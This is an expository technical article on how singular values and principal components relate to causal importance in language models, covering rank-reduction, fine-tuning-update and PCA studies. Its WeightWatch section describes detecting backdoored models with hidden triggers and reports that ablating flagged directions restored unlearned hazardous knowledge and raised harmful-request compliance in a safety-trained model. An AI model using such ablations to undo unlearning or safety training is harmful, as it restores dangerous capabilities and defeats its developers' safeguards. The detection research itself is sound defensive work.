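For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero and the density is a quarter circle that peaks there, so many singular values are tiny even before training. An MLP matrix in Pythia-410M, one of the models in the study, measures 1,024 by 4,096. With random entries, its singular values would run from $32s$ to $96s$, with none near zero. In an oblong matrix like this one, a value well below the lower edge therefore suggests that training shrank that direction relative to the others.

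Staats and colleagues found singular values outside these edges in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had many unusually large values, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the random pattern. Pythia's MLP matrices, the up-projection $W_{\text{in}}$ and the down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$, had both unusually large and unusually small values.

To check that the outliers came from learning, the researchers compared each input singular vector with the principal components of the activations entering the layer, and recorded the cosine of the angle for the best match. In one of BERT's up-projections, this cosine was above 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and much lower in between. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.12. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to line up with the activations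 within the first thousand training steps, but those with the smallest did so only late in training.

Staats and colleagues set $s$ from the actual variance of each matrix, which includes the contribution of the large outliers. This raises both edges of the baseline, so some ordinary singular values could fall below the lower edge. The match with the activations makes it unlikely that this explains all the values below that edge.

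More importantly, the baseline shows where training changed a matrix, but a network can also depend on parts that training never changed. In an experiment from the same paper, a small image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for one trained throughout. The researchers then deleted singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy because its later layers had come to depend on details of the random matrices.

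### Deleting one tenth at a time

For the main test, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. They picked one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, set the same tenth to zero in every block of the network, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did less damage, so importance roughly followed size. In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values had much effect. In the MLP up-projections and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

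That result is more surprising because the ten deletions differ in size. Deleting a direction with singular value $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the squared size of the matrix. In a random matrix of the shape above, the largest direction has nine times the squared size of the smallest, and training widens the gap. Some of the damage from deleting the largest tenth must therefore come from the larger change to the matrix. Deleting the smallest tenth is the smallest change that lowers the rank by that amount, yet it did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

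One possible reason is that large inputs can make up for a small gain. Training may have shrunk some directions because the inputs there are very large, and the remaining signal could still be substantial. The overlap measurements fit this explanation but do not establish it, because they show which principal component matches best, not how much variance it has.

### Why deleting small directions can improve a score

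An earlier result seems to contradict this. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that replacing single weight matrices with their truncated SVDs often made language models better at answering questions, with no further training. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), requires choosing the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the rank to keep. For each model and dataset, they picked the best combination using 20% of the questions and tested it on the other 80%.

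| Accuracy | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, after LASER | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, after LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts about people and things) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| FEVER (true and false claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Bias in Bios (gender from a biography) | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| HotPotQA (harder open questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |

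The gains depended on which matrices were cut. On CounterFact, cutting the early MLP matrices of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, made its answers worse. Cuts from about layer 20 onwards improved them, and cuts to attention matrices made little difference. The model also became slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity on its training data rising from 4.8 to 5.0 after a cut to an MLP input matrix.

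The gains hold on separate questions, so they are not just luck in the search. But because LASER searches for the matrix to reduce, it shows only that many tasks have at least one matrix whose smaller directions hurt performance. It does not show that small directions are generally useless or harmful.

On the questions that LASER fixed, the original GPT-J had often answered with a very common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the smaller directions of the matrix, which LASER deletes, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They concluded that the smaller directions add noise that masks facts the model has learned only weakly. Most of the facts that LASER recovered appeared rarely in the training data.

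Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer the more specific explanation that MLP layers learn which words usually follow which. When they applied LASER to Pythia-1B, the probability of "the" after the prompt "Madrid is located in" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, while that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. "The" is a reasonable prediction of ordinary text, since a sentence may well continue "in the centre of Spain", but it counts as wrong on the benchmark, which tests factual knowledge.

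They also reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer. In its training data, a fixed noise token followed a trigger token half the time. Otherwise, the next token was one the model could find earlier in the sequence. The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time. With the second MLP removed, it gave the token from the sequence a probability of about 98%. The MLP had learned to predict the noise token after the trigger, and the attention layers had learned to look up the answer. This explains well why cuts to late MLPs help with facts. It is less clear why the association with the noise token should be in the *small* singular directions, because the 98% figure comes from removing the whole MLP.

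LASER is evidence against ranking directions by singular value, despite its reputation. Deleting the smaller directions cut the probability of "the" from one half to less than 3%, so they had a large causal effect on the output, and that effect had lowered the benchmark score. However, LASER does not show which of the deleted directions were responsible. According to Chen and colleagues, the best setting often keeps less than 20% of the rank, so the cut removes the middle of the spectrum as well as the tail.

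### Cutting before or after fine-tuning

In the 2022 compression paper that introduced Fisher-weighted SVD, Hsu and colleagues found that small singular values were essential. Staats and colleagues propose that this result differs from Sharma and colleagues' because of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them, while Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning of their own.

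Staats and colleagues tested this using BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between five runs, but deleting it afterwards made accuracy drop sharply. Deleting the largest tenth was harmful in both cases, and after fine-tuning it left the model close to guessing.

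The paper concludes that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show that they were unimportant before it. The two versions differ in more than timing, because only the model that was cut first could repair the damage through training. The directions with small singular values may have mattered just as much before fine-tuning but been easy to replace. A third version, in which the model is fine-tuned, cut, and then fine-tuned a little more, would help separate these possibilities. If accuracy recovered, repair would explain much of the difference. The paper's own results for Pythia are also a counterexample, because that model had no fine-tuning and the smallest tenth of the singular values in its MLP matrices still mattered.

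The results may conflict because the experiments deleted different things and measured different outcomes. Sharma and colleagues removed singular values from one matrix, chosen because the removal helped, and counted correct answers. In the Pythia test, Staats and colleagues removed them from every matrix of a type and measured how well the model predicted text. The two papers agree on text prediction, since LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at it.

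Staats and colleagues also warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model might undo its alignment. This is a reasonable worry, but they did not test it. The BoolQ experiment also does not show that fine-tuning mainly alters the directions with small singular values. Showing that would require decomposing the weight change itself.

### Letting the task choose the directions

Deleting directions in large groups can hide big differences within a group. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead gave every singular direction in GPT-2 Small its own mask $m_k$, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They left the model's weights alone and trained only the masks, to minimise

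$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_m\right) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

Here $p$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero if they are identical. The second term penalizes every direction that stays on, so a direction is kept only if it is needed for the task.

In the output-value and MLP matrices, turning a direction down replaces its contribution with the one it would have made on a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. In the query-key matrices, turning a direction down only shrinks its contribution toward zero.

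The researchers used three tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model has to name the person who receives something, as in the earlier example with Simon and Andrew. In the pronoun task, it completes a tag question about a named person with "he" or "she". In Greater-Than, it reads that something lasted from the year 1314 to the year "13" and has to complete the second year with two digits that make it later than the first.

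| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |

A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same top answer. It is only a third for Greater-Than, but this may overstate the damage, because many years are correct on each prompt and a small shift in the probabilities could replace one valid answer with another. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the masked model still picks later years.

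Ahmad and colleagues state that their chosen directions gave a substantially lower KL divergence than either the directions with the largest singular values or a random choice. They give no figures for these two baselines, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Some advantage was nearly certain, because the masks were trained on the task and singular values are computed without reference to it. Training masks over a random set of perpendicular directions would be a stricter test of whether singular directions are special.

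The individual masks are more informative. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) helps with the indirect-object task by attending to names. The first singular direction of its query-key matrix has a mask of 0.53 and responds to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, 20 to 25 times more strongly than to later tokens. Direction 7 has a mask of 0.64 and separates names and other entities (average score +3.5) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.4). Direction 28 picks out names, and tends to score a name higher the first time it appears. It has the smallest singular value of the three but the largest mask, 0.97.

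The pronoun task gives an even clearer example. The largest singular value that Ahmad and colleagues list for this task, 22.07, belongs to the leading output-value direction of a head in layer 11. That direction's mask is almost zero, even though its vocabulary list is full of words like "her" and "herself", which would lead anyone reading the list to expect the direction to be important.

This is because the direction is about equally active whether the answer is "he" (0.755) or "she" (0.774). How much a direction distinguishes the two cases depends on its singular value times the change in its activation, here $22.07 \times 0.019 \approx 0.4$. The leading direction of a head in layer 10 has a mask of 1. Its singular value is only 9.15, but its activation changes by 0.925, which gives about 8.5.

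The layer 11 direction may still affect the output, for example by raising the scores of feminine words on every prompt. But if the corrupted prompt differs only in gender, turning the direction off by swapping in its value from that prompt changes almost nothing. Setting the contribution to zero could have had a much larger effect.

Ahmad and colleagues then intervened on the directions that seemed to carry gender, replacing the activation of each with its average from prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five reversed every prediction. The directions clearly affect the choice of pronoun, but at normal strength they are far from a complete account of the decision. The perfect reversal that the researchers highlight depends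 on larger changes than the model normally produces. They acknowledge the general problem, writing that separating "true causal mediation from representational correlation remains an open challenge".

### One decomposition or many

All these rankings also depend on the choice to decompose the whole matrix rather than parts of it. Manvi and Tajreen compared the leading directions of whole matrices with those of separate blocks of columns, or tiles, in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They measured each direction's energy lift, which is how much its share of the layer's squared output exceeds the share for a random direction. In layer 18's down-projection, the lift averaged 0.172 for the tiled directions and 0.016 for the whole-matrix directions. In the last layer, both had a lift of 0.013.

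The gap in layer 18 is weak evidence about which directions matter because, as in layer 12, the tiled directions can overlap and count the same output more than once.

The study's main result is that the method passed in all 182 combinations of layer and matrix type, but the criteria for passing were very lenient. The test of causal effect checked whether a direction's word list predicted how adding that direction would change the logits. A rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass, as was an overlap score of 0.05 between the two lists of top 20 tokens, which two shared tokens would satisfy. The first six layers were exempt, and five of the seven matrix types skipped this test. For each combination, the software also tried several tile sizes and kept the best result that passed. The energy figures usefully describe what the layers write, but the passes are weak evidence that the directions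 cause anything.

### The far end of the unembedding matrix

Singular values should indicate importance most reliably in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, because it produces the logits directly. A direction with a small singular value in $W_U$ barely changes them. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" and asks whether Llama 2 models use them.

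He removed everything from the residual stream after a given layer except the directions with the largest singular values in $W_U$, and measured the loss on 405 passages of text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss dropped abruptly when he put the last 5% of directions back. This is evidence that the dark directions are not a dumping ground, since removing them would then have done little harm.

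The explanation is a behaviour called an attention sink. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Models learn to direct this attention to the first token, a marker that begins every text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very large vector to the residual stream at that position, almost entirely in the dark directions. Later heads use this vector to find the sink. Because $W_U$ filters out nearly all of it, the vector can stay in the stream for most of the network's depth without disturbing the predictions.

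Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the filtered directions with those from the same position in a different text, instead of deleting them. The first token has the same vector in every text, so the swap left the sink intact while scrambling every other position. The abrupt drop disappeared, but it came back when he filtered only the first token.

He also found that much of the rest of the stream could be removed with little harm as long as the sink was preserved. Deleting 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The deleted directions all had small singular values, but none were from the darkest 5%. The first direction in head 9.6 of GPT-2 may be the other half of the same mechanism, since it makes the head attend to the first token.

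The singular values of $W_U$ accurately measure how strongly each direction in the residual stream affects the logits directly. In this case they miss the effect of the dark directions, which act through the attention heads in between. This suggests using the singular values to judge a direction's importance only at the very end of the network, after the last attention heads.

The directions with the largest singular values do not always matter most for a model's predictions. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final vector before the unembedding in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced the vector's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values by its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes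 in random directions. The changes in the smallest directions moved the logits less, as expected, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times more.

This is possible because the size of a change in the logits and the size of its effect on the prediction are different sums. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$, after subtracting the average change over all $V$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the token's probability. The squared size of the change in the logits is

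$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2,$$

while for small changes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\, (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2.$$

$D$ counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs involve tokens the model would never choose. $F$ weights each pair by its tokens' probabilities, so only plausible tokens affect it much. A unit change along a singular direction has $D = \sigma^2$, so the singular value measures how much that direction affects the vocabulary as a whole.

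A direction with a large singular value can affect a model's choice of token less than one with a small singular value. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a unit push along one direction might raise half of the logits by 0.1, including those of "cup" and "glass", and lower the other half by 0.1. A unit push along a second direction might raise the logit of "cup" by 1, lower that of "glass" by 1, and change no others. These two patterns are at right angles, so both can be singular directions of the same matrix, with singular values of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. If the text is "She poured the milk into the" and the model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", the first push doesn't change the odds between them, while the second multiplies the odds in favour of "cup" by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

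Xu found the same pattern in the real models, where the bottom directions account for a large share of the difference between the two most likely tokens. For most of the spectrum, the effect on the prediction per unit of $D$ was within about a factor of two of the effect of random changes. This effect rose steeply only in the last few groups of directions.

However, the directions with the smallest singular values changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47 to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Because the comparison was with random directions, it also does not show that the smallest singular directions matter more than the largest for a push of the same length.

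Keeping the directions with the largest singular values can be a poor way to compress a model. Xu found that truncating the unembedding by singular value distorted the logits less than truncating it at random, but increased the loss more. When he ranked the same singular directions by their effect on the prediction instead, truncation did less damage than random truncation.

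## The leading directions of a fine-tuning update

To see what fine-tuning changed, one can decompose the weight change, $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix. Deleting small singular values from the fine-tuned model can ruin it, but doesn't show those changes.

Given the same incoming vector $a$, the outputs of the two matrices differ by exactly $\Delta W a$, so every direction in this SVD comes from the latest round of training. The leading directions of the whole fine-tuned matrix can be unaffected by that training. Suppose $W_0$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and training raises the 1 to 1.1. The weight change has a single nonzero singular value, 0.1, with singular vectors along the second axis. The leading direction of the fine-tuned matrix is still the first axis, whose entry training did not change.

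A weight change is also often close to low rank, meaning that a few directions make up most of it. For a layer that computes $z = Wv$, the gradient of a loss $f$ with respect to $W$ is $(\nabla_z f)\, v^\top$, which has rank one. If every step of gradient descent uses the same input $v$, with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$\Delta W = -\eta \left(\sum_t \nabla_z f_t\right) v^\top,$$

which still has rank one after any number of steps. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, offer this as an intuition for why a pattern that recurs throughout the training data should leave a large direction behind. Real training mixes many inputs, and $v$ itself shifts as earlier layers learn, so real updates have more directions than this.

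### Monitoring a model through its weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, decomposes the weight changes of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection. From each it keeps the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values. While the model runs, WeightWatch computes the cosine between each token's activation and each of these directions. It records the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations, then flags any input with a token outside that range. The method requires the original model's weights, but no training data and no examples of the behaviour it should catch.

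A new ordinary input is equally likely to rank anywhere among $n$ inputs along a given direction, so it sets a new minimum or maximum there with probability $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% with 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, probably because the same unusual inputs go out of range along many directions at once.

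Most of the tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The others used models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or a capability. Some of the backdoored models were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices. The product of these matrices is the weight change, so the rank of the change cannot exceed a chosen number $r$.

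| Model | Relevant inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
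| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.90% |

An input counts as caught in these rates if the monitor flagged it by the end of the model's reply. The paper's summary of "93% to 100%" for backdoors leaves out the LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that model's weak result to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with nonsense words as triggers, detection rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words are at most part of the explanation. Training data quality also mattered. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, produced incoherent text, and the monitor caught only 56% of triggered replies for one trigger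 type.

The most useful direction is not always the largest. In one model with a poisoned reward, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth largest in its matrix.

Detection shows only that a direction is correlated with the new behaviour. To get causal evidence, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the component of the activation along flagged directions, which they call steering, although it is an ablation. In Zephyr-RMU, this restored 77% of the original model's performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on a test of hacking, with little effect on general knowledge. In the Circuit Breaker model, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%, but only when combined with a short addition to the prompt, so the directions don't account for the whole increase. The intervention was least effective on the Harry Potter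 model, despite that model's 91% detection rate.

WeightWatch can also suggest what an ordinary chat model learned in fine-tuning. Among roughly 1,000 directions in each of three models, 26 in Qwen 2.5 had labels that mentioned emoji, compared with two in Llama 3.1 and one in OLMo. Qwen also used emoji most, in half of its replies to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% of replies and Llama in 6%, although OLMo had fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji.

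### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank weight change can be strong enough to put a new direction among the largest in the whole matrix. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call such a direction an intruder dimension. Let $x_i$ be the singular vectors of $W_0$ and $y_j$ a high-ranked singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix. Then $y_j$ is an intruder if

$$\max_i\, |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \epsilon$$

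for some small threshold $\epsilon$. The original vectors span the whole space, so it may seem odd that a new one could be unlike all of them. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only $1/64$, or 0.016, with each.

Whether an intruder appears depends on the strength of the update. Suppose $W_0$ is diagonal, with 4,096 diagonal entries evenly spaced from 1 to 2, and the update is $s\,uu^\top$, where $u$ is a unit vector with equal components. When $s = 0.1$, the leading singular vector of the updated matrix still has a cosine of about 0.88 with that of $W_0$. When $s = 10$, its highest cosine with any singular vector of $W_0$ is about 0.016.

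Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the top 10 singular vectors of each matrix in RoBERTa-base trained on six classification tasks and in LLaMA2-7B trained on code or mathematics. LoRA produced them at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with a generous threshold of 0.6 or more. LoRA at rank 2,048 produced none in the model trained on mathematics.

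*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. It reports that full fine-tuning left the top singular vectors of LLaMA3-8B nearly perpendicular to the original ones, but it compares only vectors at the same position in the ranking. If the first and second vectors swap places, the cosine between the old and new vectors falls to zero at both positions, although neither direction is new. The definition of an intruder avoids this problem by comparing each vector with all the original ones.

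To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the highest-ranked intruder in each matrix, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and rescaled it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the intruder unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. They measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, defined as the increase in loss on text like that used in the original training. In LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics with a rank of 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy by 0.1%. In RoBERTa, fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, $\lambda = 0.7$ reduced forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening intruders increased forgetting, as did weakening nearby original directions with similar singular values. The latter result rules out the possibility that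 shrinking any large direction would reduce forgetting.

These intruders therefore have a clear causal effect, but mostly on what the model forgets. The largest new direction in these models is not the new skill. The skill may still depend partly on the intruders, because 30% or 70% of their strength remained in the two results. Forgetting also has other causes, since full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders and usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA added intruders with each task, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than under full fine-tuning.

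A later paper, *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), predicts the update strength at which an intruder appears in each layer. In interventions of equal size, layers above the predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting each layer's update based on its threshold cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without reducing performance on the new task.

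### Reinforcement learning and the original leading directions

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. They found that this training mostly preserves the leading singular directions of the *original* weights. In Qwen3-8B, it barely rotated them, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed answers, rotated them much more.

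Part of this difference may come from the size of the updates. Wedin's theorem, the counterpart of Davis–Kahan for singular vectors, bounds the rotation of the top $k$ directions:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the largest singular value of the weight change. A small enough update cannot rotate well-separated directions far, wherever it points. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, measured both kinds of update in one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The supervised update was 0.83% of the size of the original weights, and the reinforcement-learning update was 0.07%.

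Experiments that restrict training give better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues let reinforcement learning change only the half of the weights that contribute most to the leading directions (the principal weights), the model learned worse than under any other restriction they tried, including training only the other half. Training the non-principal weights together with the smallest weights, about 70% of the total, came close to normal training. They also tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading directions of $W_0$. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

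Their rotation experiment is harder to interpret. They rotated the weights in two layers without changing what the network computes, then repeated the training. In those layers, the positions of the changed weights no longer matched those from the original run better than chance. But a rotation moves a change to different positions in the matrix, so we would expect some loss of overlap even if training had changed the network's function in the same way.

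None of this means that the update has no leading directions of its own. In the example with entries 10 and 1, the update avoids the original leading direction completely and still consists of a single direction. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested this by keeping only the largest singular direction of each weight change and rescaling it to the size of the full update:

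$$\Delta \hat W = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1}\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top,$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the version of the rescaling given in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026). Averaged over models trained by reinforcement learning, this one direction per matrix reached 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried other single directions, accuracy fell as the singular value fell, so here the ranking by size did match the ranking by effect.

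The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes the accuracy the model already had before fine-tuning. In one run, the model had reached 76% of its final average score after a tenth of the training. The rescaling also makes the leading direction stronger than training did. Yu and colleagues measured a reinforcement-learning update in which the leading direction typically held about 6% of the squared size, so rescaling would multiply it by about four. The test shows that an amplified leading direction can be enough to reach nearly the same accuracy, but the omitted directions may also have contributed to the original gain. Cai and colleagues found that several of them improved reasoning when added alone.

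Yu and colleagues applied a similar test to on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them token by token. They kept the top 1% of directions in each matrix, scaled the update back to its original size, and tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition. They repeated the test with supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

| AIME 2024 score | Original model | Fully trained | Top 1% of directions, rescaled |
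|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |

The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. With the rescaled supervised update, the model scored 1.7%, far below the original model, so the update did damage. That damage may come more from the rescaling than from the directions. The supervised update was 17 times as large as the distillation update and less concentrated, so restoring its full size amplified a few directions of an already large change. Repeating the test without rescaling would show whether the leading directions lack the new skill or whether amplifying them broke the model.

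### A medical update spread over thousands of directions

Some updates hardly have leading directions. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two medical models by subtracting the weights of the general models they came from. Adding the weight change of the text-processing layers back to Gemma-3-4B reproduced 97% of MedGemma's gain on 1,810 medical questions. For HuatuoGPT-o1, which came from Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 118%, which is within sampling error of the full gain. Those weight changes therefore contain whatever produced the higher scores.

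In MedGemma, the top 32 directions held on average only 3 to 4% of the squared size of the change in an MLP matrix, and 10 to 14% in an attention matrix. In one heavily changed MLP matrix, it took 1,441 of 2,560 directions to reach 80%. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix of the same shape would have about 2.7% in its top 32 directions, so the MLP updates are only slightly more concentrated than noise.

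The audit used the spectra as a "routing step" to help choose what to test, then intervened on whole groups of matrices. It did not test how single directions affect the answers. Even these groups failed to explain the gains from fine-tuning. The MLP changes alone reproduced 70% of MedGemma's gain, but random parts of the update with the same number of parameters reproduced 81% on average. Without those controls, the MLP result would have looked like evidence of where medical knowledge is stored.

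### What makes the leading directions informative

The contrast between the backdoors and the medical models suggests that the variety of the training data affects how informative the leading directions are. A trigger changes the weights in much the same way each time it appears, as in the rank-one argument, while medical training changes them in thousands of ways. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce informative leading directions when it teaches something narrow. In the runs Yu and colleagues followed, supervised updates spread over more directions during training, but updates from on-policy distillation stayed concentrated.

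The nominal rank of a LoRA update is a poor measure of how many directions the update mainly uses. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that the gradients had an effective rank near 1 whatever LoRA rank the researchers chose.

Concentration is not the whole explanation either. Yu and colleagues found that the top 16 directions held almost the same share of one supervised update (18.5%) as of one reinforcement-learning update (19.6%). Yet Cai and colleagues found that a single direction was usually enough after reinforcement learning, while supervised updates needed many more. Their supervised updates were also 10 to 100 times larger and shifted the model's token embeddings noticeably, which reinforcement learning hardly did. A large update can change much of the network besides the skill being taught, and its largest directions may reflect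 those other changes, as the intruder dimensions did.

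## Principal components of activations: variance against causal effect

Principal components depend on the inputs as well as the network, so the choice of inputs affects the leading directions. Researchers have used PCA on networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1991 case in which Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word.

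### What goes into the first component

Anyone who runs PCA on a layer has to decide whether to subtract the mean, which tokens to include and how many components to keep.

Without subtracting the mean $\mu$, the calculation would use $C + \mu\mu^\top$ instead of the covariance matrix $C$. If $\mu$ is long, the first direction would then point mostly along it. Centring removes the extra term, but the first direction can still lie close to the mean. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the mean and the first component of the centred activations, an angle of about 18 degrees.

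A few enormous activations that all point the same way would produce this pattern. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens have the value $M$ along a direction $v$, all other tokens have the value zero there, and the variance in all other directions adds up to $T$. The mean is then $pMv$, the variance along $v$ is $p(1-p)M^2$, and the share of the variance along $v$ is

$$\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + T}.$$

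With $p = 0.01$, $M = 50$ and $T = 1$, the share is 96%. One token in a hundred is enough to determine the first component, and centring does not prevent this.

The results of PCA can therefore depend heavily on which tokens are included. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA to the middle layers of several models, first on all tokens, then without the first position of each text, and then also without special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker.

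| Share of variance in the first component | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, a single position accounts for almost the whole effect. Pythia and Qwen also have very large activations later in the text, which can be just as rare. In an early layer of the related model Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens whose activation vectors had extreme lengths cut the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

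The first component's share of the variance also depends on passage length. In another measurement on Pythia-160M, the share was 88% with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of the first component's variance to that of all the others combined was about 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5, falling roughly fourfold each time passage length quadrupled. The formula predicts this if each passage contributes about the same number of outliers, because $p$ is then inversely proportional to length.

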